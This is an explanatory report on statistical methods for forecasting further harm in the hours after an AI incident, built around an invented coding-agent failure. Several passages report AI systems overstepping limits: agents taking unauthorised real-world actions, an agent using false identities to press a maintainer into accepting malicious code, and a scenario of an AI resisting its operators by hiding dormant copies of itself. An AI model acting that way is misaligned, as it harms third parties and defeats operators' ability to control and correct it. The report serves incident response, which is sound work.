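# Forecasting further harm in the hours and days after a serious AI incident

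## What is being forecast, and who needs it

Forecasting follow-on harm from an AI incident means estimating, in the hours and days after a deployed AI system fails seriously, how likely the failure is to do more damage. Seismologists do something similar when they estimate the chance of strong aftershocks, as do epidemiologists when they project the next weeks of an outbreak. Governments and researchers have published emergency plans for AI incidents, and there are several databases of past incidents, but nobody appears to have built and validated a forecasting system for the hours after an AI failure. Much of the method therefore has to come from older fields, and it is unclear at each step whether AI systems behave enough like earthquakes or epidemics for the method to work.

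Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. Follow-on harm is harm that occurs after people have recognised the incident and is causally connected to it.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares published definitions of an AI incident, which differ on whether near-harm counts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near-harm as well as harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU AI Act define incidents by harm that has happened. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt. A definition that includes near-harm suits a forecaster better, because a deletion that a customer's backup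 happened to undo is nearly as good evidence about the next deletion as one that destroyed a month of the customer's work.

Three US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have since added a definition based on cause. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the term "control incident" only for significant actions that an AI agent takes in breach of its operator's limits and without direction from the operator or an attacker. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The term excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the agent reads, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. The difference matters to an investigator,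 but a duty engineer in the first hours often cannot tell which case it is and needs a forecast either way, so the definition of an incident used here does not depend on cause.

Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved problems how to decide when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. A forecaster can avoid most of this problem by counting harms instead, such as how many customers lose data.

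### An invented example, and the people who would use the forecast

This invented example is also used in later sections. A company hosts 10,000 deployments of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for customers. For simplicity, each deployment belongs to a different customer, and a faulty update reaches all of them at 00:00. By 06:00 three customers have reported that the agent destroyed their data, and at 06:00 the company orders a rollback to the previous version. The question to forecast is whether another customer will lose data in the next 24 hours.

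The case is fictional but plausible. RAND, the US research institute, lists agents wiping company codebases among the failures of AI systems already in use. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned in 2026 that the open-source agent OpenClaw might misread a user's instructions and delete emails or core production data (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

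The company's duty team needs an answer soonest. It can either wait for the rollback or switch off all 10,000 deployments, including the thousands that are working properly. Each customer has to choose whether to disconnect the agent and lose a day's work or leave it running and perhaps lose the data. Regulators, who under some laws must receive a report within as little as 24 hours, have to decide whether to warn other companies that use the same model. If the deployments include a hospital or a payment network, emergency authorities also need a forecast, mostly to decide whether to have people and equipment ready.

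Customers are the easiest of these to overlook. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counted roughly 30 unauthorised actions by AI agents that four large AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and OpenAI told Australia of one breach 84 days after it happened. He objects that the agencies' guidance is written for organisations that train or evaluate agents, while none of the victims was doing either when the agents reached them. The agencies do ask developers to notify affected parties, so his complaint is partly about who the guidance equips. Even so, customers can use a 24-hour forecast only if they hear of the incident within that time.

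Responders also have little time to build a forecasting model. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A team that starts choosing a statistical model at 06:00 will probably not have agreed on one by the time it is needed. This is why there is interest in pre-configured models, whose structure, starting values and data sources the operator fixes before the incident, so that the team only has to add the evidence at 06:00.

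### Four routes to further harm

More harm can come about in four quite different ways, and a measure that closes one may leave the others open.

The simplest cause of further harm is that the fault is still running. Each of the 10,000 deployments may delete something until the rollback removes its bad update. The risk depends mostly on how many deployments still have the update and how long they keep it.

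Harm can also spread, or someone can copy it. One deployment may write faulty code into a shared library that other customers then install, or an agent may pass instructions to other agents. Each harmful event then makes further ones more likely, which is not true when a fault strikes deployments independently. Coordinated agents are the most worrying version, and a later section examines the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which covers the same NIST workshop, reports that isolating a single host may not stop further unauthorised activity, because agents reach many tools and connected services.

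Further harm can also come from what the system left behind. The coding agent may have scheduled a clean-up script for midnight, or saved a password where a stranger can find it, and rolling back the agent undoes neither. In one of the disclosed cases in the TechRadar article, a security vendor and 14 other systems installed a malicious software package. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers a more extreme possibility, in which an AI system works against its operators and may install dormant copies of itself on scattered devices even after they have contained it. He separates containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from threat neutralisation, which removes it, because relaxing containment before neutralisation is complete brings back the original threat.

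Finally, the response itself can do damage. A rollback may interrupt an agent halfway through rewriting a database, or an operator may restore last night's backup, erasing a morning of good work. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) warns that responders who misjudge the scope of an incident may suspend far more of a system than they need to. At the far end of Gruetzemacher's scale, the remedy is to shut down networks or electrical power, and he notes that a loss of power could harm people on life support. Responders cannot avoid this kind of damage just by being cautious, because the action that looks most cautious sometimes causes it.

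### A question that events can answer

A usable forecast question specifies the harm, the forecast window (the period the forecast covers), the population exposed and the response assumed. "Is it over?", which everyone wants to know at 06:00, specifies none of these, so nobody can put a probability on it. For the invented case, a usable question might be, "Between 06:00 today and 06:00 tomorrow, will at least one of the other 9,997 customers lose data because of the faulty update, if the rollback goes ahead and the company does not take the service offline?"

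Leaving out any of these parts makes the number ambiguous. The harm, for example, must be a new loss. If a fourth customer reports at 09:00 that the agent wiped a database at 04:00, the loss is old, so the answer to the question is still no, although the report is evidence about how dangerous the update was. Forecasters also have to decide beforehand whether a loss counts if the customer restores everything from a backup. In this example, it does. The phrase "because of the faulty update" covers losses from the midnight script and the botched rollback as well as deletions by the running agent.

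The window matters because the same situation can carry a small risk over one hour and a large one over a day. The population matters because the rollback may not reach customers who run the agent on their own machines, if there are any.

People leave out the assumed response more often than any other part of a forecast, and that omission does the most damage. If the duty team hears that there is an 80% chance of further losses, switches everything off and sees none, the forecast was not wrong, because it assumed the team would do something else. A team choosing between two actions needs a forecast for each so that it can compare them.

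### Rates, exposure and updating

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm. For example, ten thousand deployments running for six hours have 60,000 deployment-hours of exposure. The event rate is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure. If the three reported losses are the only ones so far, a crude estimate of the rate is three per 60,000 deployment-hours, or one per 20,000. Multiplying the rate by future exposure gives the expected number of further events.

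An expected number is not yet a probability, and it can exceed one. The conversion, for a known rate, is

P(at least one event) = 1 − exp(−expected number)

where exp is the exponential function. The formula comes from asking how likely it is that nothing happens. Call the expected number m and cut the exposure into n tiny slices, each with a chance m/n of an event. The chance that all the slices stay quiet is (1 − m/n) multiplied by itself n times, and as the slices shrink this approaches exp(−m). Whatever remains is the chance of at least one event. The derivation requires that the slices be independent, so the formula suits a fault that strikes deployments separately and fails when one event sets off another.

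In the example, the forecast depends heavily on the response, even with the same evidence about the fault. If the rollback did nothing, the faulty version would run for 240,000 deployment-hours over the next 24 hours. The expected number of further losses would be 12, and at least one would be almost certain. If the faulty version instead runs for only another 10,000 deployment-hours in total before the rollback reaches every copy, the expected number falls to 0.5 and the probability of at least one further loss falls to 39%.

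The operator does not know the rate, although the reasoning so far assumed it did. Before the incident, it might have thought two kinds of faulty update equally likely: a slow one that destroys data once per 100,000 deployment-hours and a fast one that does so once per 10,000. These two equally weighted rates form a very simple starting value, the probability distribution someone gives to a quantity before using evidence from the incident at hand (statisticians call it a prior). Over the next 10,000 deployment-hours, the chance of a further loss is 10% with the slow fault and 63% with the fast one, so the forecast before any evidence is their average, 36%.

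Updating means shifting the weights towards whichever possibility made the evidence more likely. Over the first 60,000 deployment-hours, the slow fault would produce 0.6 losses on average and the fast one 6. The probability of exactly three losses is about 2% under the slow fault and about 9% under the fast one. The ratio is roughly 4.5 to 1, so the weight on the fast fault rises from 50% to 82%, and the forecast rises from 36% to 53%. The correct method is to work out the probability under each rate and then take the weighted average. Averaging the two expected numbers before applying the formula gives 57%, which is too high because the formula flattens out as the expected number grows.

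The weakest input is probably the count of three, because it includes only reported losses and some customers will still be asleep. If responders have heard of only half the losses so far, the crude rate doubles and the 39% becomes 63%. The operator also can't assume that its own monitoring has caught the rest. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services, which found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

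### What the emergency plans ask responders to assess

The three US agencies' plan comes closest to this problem of those published so far. The agencies ask organisations to prepare severity scores, drills and the means to block or terminate agents quickly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out what responders should do after detection. They should find out whether similar agents took part or have the same control failure, pause those agents, revoke any credentials that the agent accessed, and remove backdoors and hidden communication channels. Before a restart, they should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it, and document the remaining risk they accept.

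These are close to the questions a forecaster would ask. The check on similar agents can help show whether faults are still running or have spread, and the search for backdoors can help show what the system left behind. But none of the ten practices, as the National Law Review describes them, includes estimating the probability of further harm over a stated period. The obvious place for that estimate is under "residual risk", which a team could report as a number or simply as "low". The practices are also voluntary and mainly for training and evaluation, although the agencies say they may apply to deployers. Guidance closer to the invented case may follow, as MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering adding a part on AI misuse and malfunction to its main incident-response publication.

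The other plans are further from a forecast. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They find no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Their main recommendations concern shared detection criteria, escalation protocols, exercises and containment, and don't include a numerical estimate of what happens next. It would be hard to set a sensible threshold without such an estimate, because a threshold has to apply to some quantity.

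China has the most developed official structure. Its emergency law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The national standards committee TC260 has applied those phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. For the response phase, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers fix safety problems quickly, restrict access to the dangerous model and report to the authorities. Their closest equivalent to a forecast is regular testing of models for dangerous capabilities, which they describe as a real-time indicator of catastrophic risk. Such testing measures what a model could do, but it gives a responder little help in predicting whether a fault already present in 10,000 deployments will cause harm again tonight. They say they care more about prevention, which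 they compare to fire-resistant building codes, than about the equivalent of fire escapes. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for mass monitoring and prevention. Of the three, only AI lacks an established practice of forecasting what follows an event.

Gruetzemacher's framework covers response and deliberately leaves out detection and verification. It matches three classes of severity to measures of increasing force, from closer monitoring and targeted isolation up to the shutdown of critical infrastructure. In the top class, he would accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome. Nobody can justify such a shutdown by the harm already done. It requires a forecast of what would happen without the shutdown, which the classes do not supply. Any number given in such an emergency may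 be guesswork, but an official who orders the shutdown without one is acting on the same guess without having written it down.

These numbers are hard to supply because several of the best-documented cases of 2026 happened in tests, not in deployed products. The roughly 30 disclosures in the TechRadar count all arose in training or evaluation, including those that reached outsiders. In July the UK's AI Security Institute saw agents take 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 evaluation runs, though investigators found no resulting harm. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused to accept it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* cautions against reading those figures as a failure rate for commercial AI, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some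 safeguards to see the agents' full capabilities. The figures also give a rate per test run, while the duty team at 06:00 needs a rate per deployment-hour for a product with its safeguards on and a fault that nobody had tested for.

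## Estimating repeats of a fault that is still running

No one has published a failure rate for the invented coding agent, but by 06:00 the company has six hours of data on the fault from 10,000 deployments. The simplest forecasting model estimates an event rate from that data and multiplies it by the remaining exposure. This model suits a faulty update that is still running and affects each deployment independently.

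Remaining exposure should be easier to estimate, because an operator can usually count its running copies. At 95% rollback coverage (the share of running copies that the fix has reached), 500 copies keep the faulty update, and exposure over the next 24 hours falls from 240,000 deployment-hours to 12,000. This assumes the fix reaches the other 9,500 copies all at 06:00. If the rollback instead reached them at a steady pace over six hours, exposure would be 40,500 deployment-hours.

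The rate is harder to estimate. The crude estimate was one loss per 20,000 deployment-hours, and at that rate there would be exactly three losses about 22% of the time. At rates of one per 50,000 or one per 10,000, there would still be exactly three about 9% of the time. The evidence doesn't rule out either of these rates, so the forecast has to allow for both.

### Updating a rate that nobody knows

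The previous section weighed two possible rates against each other. A gamma distribution instead spreads probability over every positive rate. It has two parameters, a shape a and an exposure b. The forecaster reasons as if they had already seen a events in b deployment-hours, so the average rate is a/b. The shape a need not be a whole number.

For the invented case, suppose the operator starts from 0.5 losses in 50,000 deployment-hours, an average rate of one loss per 100,000 deployment-hours. Half a loss is very little experience, so the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about one loss per 25 million deployment-hours to one per 26,000. A later section discusses where such starting values should come from.

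The update takes three steps. The gamma distribution gives a rate λ a weight proportional to

λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ)

If the rate is λ, the probability of k events in an exposure x is (λx)^k × exp(−λx) / k!, and the part that varies with λ is

λ^k × exp(−λx)

Updating multiplies the old weight by the probability of the evidence, which gives

λ^(a+k−1) × exp(−(b+x)λ)

The updated distribution is also a gamma distribution, with shape a + k and exposure b + x. The team only has to add the new events to the shape and the new hours to the exposure, which someone can do on paper. Adding 3 events in 60,000 deployment-hours to the starting value gives a shape of 3.5 and an exposure of 110,000. The average rate is now one loss per 31,000 deployment-hours, and the middle 90% of the distribution has narrowed to between one per 102,000 and one per 16,000.

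To turn this into a forecast, take the chance of no event in a further exposure t, which is exp(−λt) for a known rate, and average it over the gamma weights. Multiplying the weights by exp(−λt) changes the exposure in the formula from b to b + t. The area under a gamma curve is proportional to 1/b^a, so the average is the ratio of the two areas, (b/(b+t))^a. For the invented case,

P(at least one more) = 1 − (110,000 / (110,000 + t))^3.5

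With no rollback, t is 240,000 and the probability is about 98%. With 95% rollback coverage, t falls to 12,000 and the probability to 30%. Before the three reports came in, the same method would have given 59% with no rollback and 10% with 95% coverage.

The crude rate of one per 20,000 would have given 45% for the 95% rollback instead of 30%, and most of the difference comes from the starting value. With only three events observed, a mildly optimistic starting estimate given the weight of 50,000 deployment-hours still has a large effect on the result. Uncertainty about the rate matters more for the number of losses. With no rollback, the model's average forecast is 7.6 further losses, with a central 90% range of 1 to 17. Treating the average rate as known would have narrowed that range to 3 to 12.

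### When the rate is not constant

The model assumes that every deployment-hour carries the same risk. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, checked a similar assumption against field data from self-driving cars. They counted 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode, not crashes) by four companies on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. After allowing for the miles driven and a steady trend, they compared the monthly scatter with what a constant-risk (Poisson) model predicts, where a ratio near 1 means a good fit. The ratio was 1.09 for Cruise, 1.12 for Zoox, 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. Once they allowed for the extra scatter, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement over time from no improvement.

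Scatter like Waymo's usually means events bunch together. For the same average, bunched events produce more quiet days and more very bad ones, so the formula would overstate the chance of any further loss and understate the chance of twenty. The gamma distribution does not correct for this, because it describes uncertainty about a single shared rate, not variation between customers or hours. All three losses may have hit customers with the same unusual database, in which case the company should count only those customers instead of all 10,000.

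Deployment-hours may also be the wrong unit of exposure. Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls for AI agents, and say that incident registries rarely record exposure, so their counts can't be converted into rates. In the invented case, the first 60,000 deployment-hours fell between midnight and 06:00, when many agents would have been idle. If customers use the agent twice as heavily over the following 24 hours, the 30% forecast becomes 50%. The company could avoid this error by counting the commands that agents run, if it logs them.

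### Separating failures from harm

A loss of data requires the agent to issue a destructive command and nothing to stop it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate these steps by splitting expected loss into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × average severity of a harm

The middle factor depends on the level of automation, scored from 0 to 1. This level is the highest of three separate scores for how far the system decides alone, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect a failure. The formula assumes that harm never occurs without a failure and that the chance of failure does not depend on the level of automation. If carrying out a faulty output always does harm, the middle factor is the probability that the faulty output gets carried out, which an operator can measure, for instance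 by timing its kill switch.

Their worked example is a lender that uses AI to process 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harm costs $50,000. If 85% of failures go through, the lender should expect 25.5 harms and a loss of $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers cut that share to 15%, it should expect 4.5 harms and a loss of $225,000. The inputs are invented. The calculation again multiplies a rate by an exposure, but here the rate is the failure rate times the share of failures that go through.

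The split helps the duty team because the team can change the middle factor faster than the first. Suppose the company requires a customer's approval for every destructive command, and this stops 85% of the commands that would otherwise have destroyed data. Each remaining deployment-hour then carries 15% of its former risk, which lowers the forecast as much as cutting exposure by 85%.

| Response from 06:00 | Equivalent exposure (deployment-hours) | Expected further losses in 24 hours | Chance of at least one |
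|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240,000 | 7.6 | 98% |
| Approval step only | 36,000 | 1.1 | 63% |
| 95% rollback only | 12,000 | 0.4 | 30% |
| Both | 1,800 | 0.06 | 6% |

The last row is the least trustworthy because the 500 copies that the rollback missed may be running on customers' own machines, where a new approval step wouldn't reach them either. In that case, the answer for both measures together is still 30%. Srivastava (2026) makes the same point more generally in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating deployed AI systems. If one safeguard misses 10% of failures and another misses 20%, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Multiplying the two rates to get 2% requires evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

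Srivastava keeps the three-way split but makes every factor depend on the whole configured system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. This removes the assumption that automation has no effect on the chance of failure. That assumption would be hard to defend for a coding agent, because giving it more freedom gives it more opportunities to go wrong. He treats harm from intended behaviour and harm from misuse separately, because both can occur without a failure. He describes the formula as an identity, not a validated forecasting model, which means it is true by definition but doesn't provide values for the factors.

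Testing supplies some of them, though slowly. Srivastava gives the standard bound for trials with no failures. At 95% confidence, 299 clean independent trials show a failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 show one below 0.1%. By the same reasoning, the company would need about 60,000 clean deployment-hours to show that a repaired version loses data less than once per 20,000 hours. The whole fleet took from midnight to 06:00 to accumulate that much running time, so a short test before restarting the service could easily miss a fault this rare.

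### One loss at Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with Knight Capital, a US broker whose automated trading system, which was ordinary software and not AI, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. They put the loss at $440 million, use 0.9 for the chance that a failure led to harm, and take $500 million as the estimated maximum exposure. Solving

$440 million ≈ P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million

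gives a failure probability of about 0.98 for each software deployment, and they conclude that failure was nearly certain.

That does not follow, because the left-hand side should be an average loss over many deployments, and they used the loss from one. If Knight had installed the software and lost nothing, the same calculation would have given a failure probability of zero. The inputs are also shaky. The 0.9 is their score for Knight's automation, not a measured probability, and replacing the $500 million with $1 billion would cut the answer to 0.49. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put the loss at $460 million in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which would give an impossible failure probability of 1.02.

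One failure is weak evidence of how often deployments fail. If a forecaster began by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then counted this one deployment, the average would be 67% and the middle 90% would run from 22% to 97%. Even that is probably too high, because Srivastava and Sah picked the case knowing that it had failed. The forecaster would also need to know how many similar deployments went well. The SEC order mentions another costly error at Knight, a loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after test data got into live trading, but gives no count of successful deployments. Srivastava and Sah leave empirical validation to later work and list such counts among the data it would need. The $440 million loss helps a forecaster estimate how bad a failure at Knight could be, but helps very little in estimating how often one would happen.

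The order gives more detail about Knight's response. Knight had installed new code on its order router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. A setting meant to activate the new code instead activated an obsolete function on that server, which kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The SEC found that this "worsened the problem", because incoming orders then activated the obsolete function on those servers too. By the end, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades.

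So the attempted fix almost certainly increased the loss, but we can't tell by how much because the order doesn't include the time of the removal or a breakdown by server. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. A forecaster who had treated the removal as a rollback would have lowered their estimate of the remaining exposure just as the number of faulty servers was rising from one to as many as eight. The 30% forecast for the coding agent has the same weakness because it assumes the previous version is safe to restore. The team could restore a few copies first and watch them, but this would leave the rest exposed for longer.

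Knight also had evidence of the failure before it lost anything. Starting at about 08:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the obsolete function, all before the market opened at 09:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. A company that logs blocked or harmless destructive commands could use those logs to estimate its failure rate without waiting for customers to lose data.

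### Cruise's estimate after its robotaxi incident

Cruise, a robotaxi company, estimated how often a serious failure would recur. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which braked but still hit them. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the vehicle tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian forward. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving on average.

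Cruise based this on a review of past driving data and on simulations of similar circumstances. This is a reasonable way to study a rare event, because one collision gives little information about the rate, and simulation can show how often the software would respond wrongly if the circumstances arose. But the filing doesn't give the miles reviewed, the number of simulations, or how Cruise got from either to the result. It also doesn't specify whether the tenfold range is a confidence interval or a rough judgement. "A risk of serious injury" is also a loose definition of the event, since it could include collisions in which nobody is badly hurt.

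A forecast for a given day also needs the fleet's mileage. The filing doesn't give this, but it counts 950 affected units of the driving software. If all 950 had been in vehicles driving 100 miles a day (an invented figure), the fleet would have covered 95,000 miles a day. The chance of a recurrence in the next 24 hours would then have been between about 0.1% and 1%, and the average wait between three and a half months and nearly three years. A larger fleet would shorten the wait even if the software stayed the same.

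On those assumptions, someone considering only the next 24 hours might have kept the cars running. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, 24 days after the incident and the same day it settled on the estimate. It gave the estimate as one reason, along with a recent decision by California's Department of Motor Vehicles and a wish to improve trust. The review had taken about three weeks. A team that needs an estimate on the first day would have to run most of the simulations beforehand or accept a much wider range.

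### Counting the harm done by each hour of delay

At the other extreme, some faults do harm so often that the probability of another event stays close to 100% even after a large improvement. In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and its account posted the results publicly. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next minute is almost 100%. If X had cut the rate by nine-tenths, the chance would still have been above 99.99%. The expected count is a better measure of the response because it would have fallen from 6,700 an hour to 670.

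The 6,700 figure was probably not a peak. Gomez and colleagues credit it to the research group AI Forensics, but *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star, attributes the same number to the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. There it is an average over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Two other estimates cover longer periods and are higher. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives the New York Times's own estimate and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. The averages below are their totals divided by the hours covered.

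| Estimate | Period | Images counted | Average per hour | Cost of a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" | 6,700 | 161,000 images |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 8,300 | 200,000 images |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 11,400 | 273,000 images |

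None of the three counts measured consent. Their disagreement hardly matters for deciding whether to act today, because even the lowest count implies about 161,000 more images by tomorrow. It does matter for judging how precise the forecast is. A constant-rate model with a mean of 6,700 images an hour gives a 95% chance that the next hour's count will fall within about 160 of that mean. That range is far too narrow when a different definition of harm changes the count by thousands.

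The rate was also far from constant. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on. A forecast based on the first period would have been too low by a factor of 14. Counting the running copies would not have helped, because the relevant exposure was the number of requests. Srivastava's formula for misuse handles this better than the failure formula does. It multiplies the probability that someone attempts the misuse by the probability that the attempt succeeds, and he warns that the probability of an attempt changes in response to the system and its controls.

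X's restrictions changed the rate again. On 8 January it limited image generation by Grok's account to users who pay for certain features, which significantly reduced the number of images. The following week it said it would block all users from prompting the account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private, where outside researchers cannot count it. Forecasting the remaining harm per hour would have required a new count for the public account and an estimate little better than a guess for the app and website.

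In a related proposal, Gomez and colleagues argue that when harm is continuous, an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution should trigger escalation, because a trigger based on its presence alone would always be active.

A count per hour is also more useful to the coding agent's duty team than the 98%. With all 10,000 copies running, the average rate implies that about one more customer will lose data for every three hours the company waits. The team can compare that directly with the harm that three hours without the service would do to everyone else.

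## Estimating harm that spreads or triggers more harm

The constant-rate model does not suit harm that spreads, such as faulty code that the agent has written into a shared library. Rolling back the agent would not remove that code, and the number of running copies of the agent would be a poor measure of the danger. The forecaster would need to estimate how many further losses each loss causes, and how quickly they follow.

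### Chains of events and the reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further events that one event directly causes. If a first loss causes R others on average, those cause R² more between them, the next generation R³, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total is

R + R² + R³ + … = R / (1 − R)

This holds because multiplying the sum by R only removes its first term, so the sum minus R times the sum equals R. Statisticians call this a branching model because the events form a family tree.

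The table below gives the average for several values of R. The values in the other two columns depend on the assumption that the number of events each event directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, as event counts do in the constant-rate model.

| R | Average further events | Standard deviation | Chance of no further event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 30 | 41% |
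| 0.95 | 19 | 87 | 39% |

Forecasts become unstable as R approaches 1. Between 0.9 and 0.95, the average number of further losses per loss more than doubles, and nobody could measure R that precisely in the first hours. Suppose responders traced ten losses and found that those losses had directly caused eight more. The best estimate of R would be 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 1.6. At the bottom of that range, each loss leads on average to about half a further loss. At the top, the formula no longer applies, because each generation tends to be larger than the last until the chain runs out of victims or someone breaks it. Having only 10,000 customers would at least cap the number of victims.

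The average is also a poor guide to what usually happens. At an R of 0.9, more than half of all chains produce at most one further event, but a few very long chains raise the average to nine. Even at an R of 1.1, a chain that starts from one event dies out on its own about 82% of the time. A company that has seen several small incidents die out therefore can't conclude that its R is safely below 1.

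Responders can lower R, for instance by withdrawing the faulty version of the library. When R is just below 1, even a small reduction prevents a large share of further losses. Cutting R by 16%, from 0.95 to 0.8, lowers the average number of further losses from 19 to 4. In the constant-rate model, a 16% cut in the rate would prevent only 16% of the expected losses.

### Adding time with a self-exciting model

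The branching model gives the eventual size of a chain but not its timing, which a 24-hour forecast needs. A self-exciting model, or Hawkes process, adds it by letting each event raise the rate of later events for a while. In its simplest form, the event rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ R × β × exp(−β(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μ covers events that no earlier event caused, such as deletions by copies still running the faulty update. The sum runs over all events before t, and tᵢ is the time of event i. Each event raises the rate by R × β when it happens, and this increase then decays at rate β, which equals 0.693 divided by the half-life. The area under β × exp(−β × time) is 1, so each event eventually causes R others directly, on average, as in the branching model.

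Take a single event with an R of 0.5, a half-life of six hours and no background rate. The first day contains four half-lives, so 15/16 of the direct effect falls within it. The expected number of directly caused events is 0.5 × 15/16, or 0.47, and

P(at least one in the first day) = 1 − exp(−0.47) = 37%

If no further events occur that day, only the original event can still trigger more. The second day accounts for 15/16 of the remaining sixteenth of its expected follow-on events, or about 0.03 events, so the chance of another event falls to about 3%.

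The chance of at least one further event doesn't depend on indirect effects, where one further event causes another, because the first further event must come directly from the original one. A forecast of the number of events has to include these effects, which raise the expected number in the first day from 0.47 to 0.75. Putting 0.75 into the constant-rate formula would give a 53% chance of at least one event, which is too high because some of those events can only happen if another has happened first.

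A day without losses lowers the forecast much more under the self-exciting model than under the constant-rate model. In the invented case with no rollback, the constant-rate forecast was 98% for the first day. If that day passed without a loss, the forecast for the next would still be 84%, because the fault would still be running. A team that uses the self-exciting model for a fault that is still running will relax too early.

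The constant-rate model can also underestimate further harm. Suppose the three losses happened at 02:00, 04:00 and 05:00, each through the shared library, and that the rollback removed the faulty update everywhere at 06:00. The background rate is now zero, but the library is still in circulation. With the same R and half-life, the three losses would be expected to directly cause 1.1 more over the next 24 hours, with a 66% chance of at least one. The constant-rate model would have put that chance at zero, since no faulty copies were left running.

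Both forecasts start from the same three losses, far too few to show which model is right. A forecaster also can't count them in full as evidence of both a high background rate and a high R. The best evidence in the first hours would probably come from an engineer who can check whether the second customer had installed the library.

The half-life matters as much as R. With a half-life of 24 hours rather than six, the chance of another event after the single loss would be 22% on the first day and 12% on the second, instead of 37% and 3%. Nobody has published a half-life for harm from AI incidents, so six hours is an assumption.

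### How seismologists forecast aftershocks

The US Geological Survey (USGS) has a standard procedure for producing such forecasts quickly. Its long-standing model gives the rate of aftershocks of at least magnitude M, at time T after a mainshock, as

rate = 10^(a + b(Mmain − M)) × (T + c)^(−p)

Here a is the region's productivity, or how many aftershocks its earthquakes tend to produce, and Mmain is the size of the mainshock. The parameter b controls how much the count grows with Mmain, p controls how fast the rate falls, and c is the short initial period before the decline begins. If p is 1 and c is small, the rate after ten days is a tenth of the rate after one day.

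In the first hours, USGS has too little usable data to fit these values, so it starts from generic ones estimated from past sequences in similar regions. *Three ingredients for Improved global aftershock forecasts* (Page et al., 2016) found that average productivity varies by almost a factor of ten between regions. USGS therefore averages its forecast over a range of values of a, weighted by how likely each one is, much as the first section did with a slow and a fast fault.

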